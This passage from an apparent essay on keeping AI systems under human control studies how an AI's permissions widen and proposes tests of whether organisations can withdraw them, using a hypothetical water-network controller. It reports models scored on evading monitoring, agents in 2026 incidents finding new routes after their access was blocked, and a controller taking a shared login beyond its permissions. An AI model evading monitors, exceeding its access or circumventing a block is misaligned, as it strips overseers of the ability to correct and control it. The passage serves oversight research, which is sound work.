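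To test whether the score predicts failures, the researchers built 20 simulated scenarios with 20 cases each. A model failed a case if it achieved a harmful objective and GPT-4.1 did not catch it when reading the record afterwards. Across 13 models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84, but with so few models the standard 95 per cent interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95. The correlation was 0.57 when the researchers compared individual models on individual scenarios. They also built each scenario out of aspects that the score measures, so the score might predict unrelated failures less well.

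The score differed between models of similar ability. GPT-5.2 failed comparatively rarely, while Gemini 3 Pro was more prone to losing control, mainly because they differed in how well they evaded monitoring.

Huang and colleagues measure weak control by the model's own ability to evade monitoring, whereas theories of crime can also treat it as a fact about the surroundings, such as an unlocked door or an absent guard. For the water company, this means that a model scoring 0.2 for motive, 0.5 for capability and 0.4 for evasion, which give 0.04 when multiplied together, would get the same total whether it ran one district under three dispatchers or the whole city under none. A controller with no misaligned motive would score zero in both cases.

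Both approaches suit the incidents of 2026, in which agents broke rules. But detecting what people have granted to agents requires records about the organisation, as the table shows for the water network.

| Change | Indicators that fire | Record that would reveal it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Controller uses a shared login to reach the neighbour's valves | Unauthorised acquisition of resources | Each valve's log of commands received |
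| Engineers connect the valves | None | Dated list of all permissions |
| Dispatcher approves every suggestion | None | Share of suggestions rejected, and time spent on each |
| Valve operators retire | None | Number of staff who have run the network by hand that year |
| Factory scraps its storage tank | None | Hours each customer could manage without supply |

### Testing whether people can go back

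Records show how far a system's scope has grown, but an organisation can only find out whether it could reverse the growth by trying.

The simplest test of whether people can reverse a widening is to withdraw all of a system's permissions at once and time how long it takes. Tomašev and colleagues propose something close to this, with permissions that would expire or lapse automatically, but they do not report a trial. No organisation appears to have published the results of a planned withdrawal of permissions from an AI system it depends on. The incidents provide two unplanned results. AISI needed an hour, but nobody relied on the agents it switched off. OpenAI blocked its agents' routes on 5 and 6 July, and by 8 July they had found another. A proper test would therefore also check, some days later, whether any old login still works.

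To find out whether a service can continue without an AI system, an organisation has to run it without the system for a while, as Bainbridge recommended. Timing the withdrawal doesn't show this. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues reported a roughly comparable test in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, involving doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4 per cent of patients before AI was introduced and in 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and other changes at the centres could explain part of the drop, but it suggests that skills can fade within months and that an organisation can measure this.

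A water company could create the kind of visible boundary that Rasmussen wanted by comparing the time its staff need to take over with the time its customers can wait. Suppose the reserve tanks hold 18 hours of supply, and staff restore steady pressure by hand in 6 hours in the first annual test. If that time grows by half each year, it will be 9 hours in the second test, 13.5 in the third and just over 20 in the fourth. The company would then know, to within a year, when it had lost the ability to go back safely. It would also have had two earlier warnings, and could have built a larger tank or trained more people.

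The remaining test is to review the system's whole scope as if none of it had been approved before. The Joint Authorities Technical Review proposed something similar for aircraft. Governments have tried the same idea with spending through zero-based budgeting, which requires a department to justify its whole budget each year instead of only the increase. Nobody seems to have published a comparable exercise for an AI system's permissions.

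Reviewers might approve every permission because the network already depends on it. To avoid this, the company could ask a panel which of the controller's twenty permissions it would grant if the controller were new, and separately ask the engineers which ones they could withdraw within a week. Suppose the panel would grant 14 and the engineers could withdraw 2 of the other 6. That leaves 4 permissions that the panel would not grant today and the engineers could not quickly remove. If that number were zero every year, the worry about small approvals gradually widening the controller's scope would look exaggerated, at least for this company.

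A good result at one company wouldn't show that others could do the same, so researchers would need to repeat all three tests for several years at many organisations, some that regularly practise working without their AI systems and some that don't. Gradual widening would be reversible if the time people need to take over stayed within the safety margin while the systems' scope grew. If it stayed there only in organisations that practise, regular practice would be a fairly cheap remedy. The most worrying result would be if that time kept growing despite regular practice, because the network would then have become too complicated for people to run. Organisations that volunteer for such tests are probably better prepared than others, so a regulator might have to require them.
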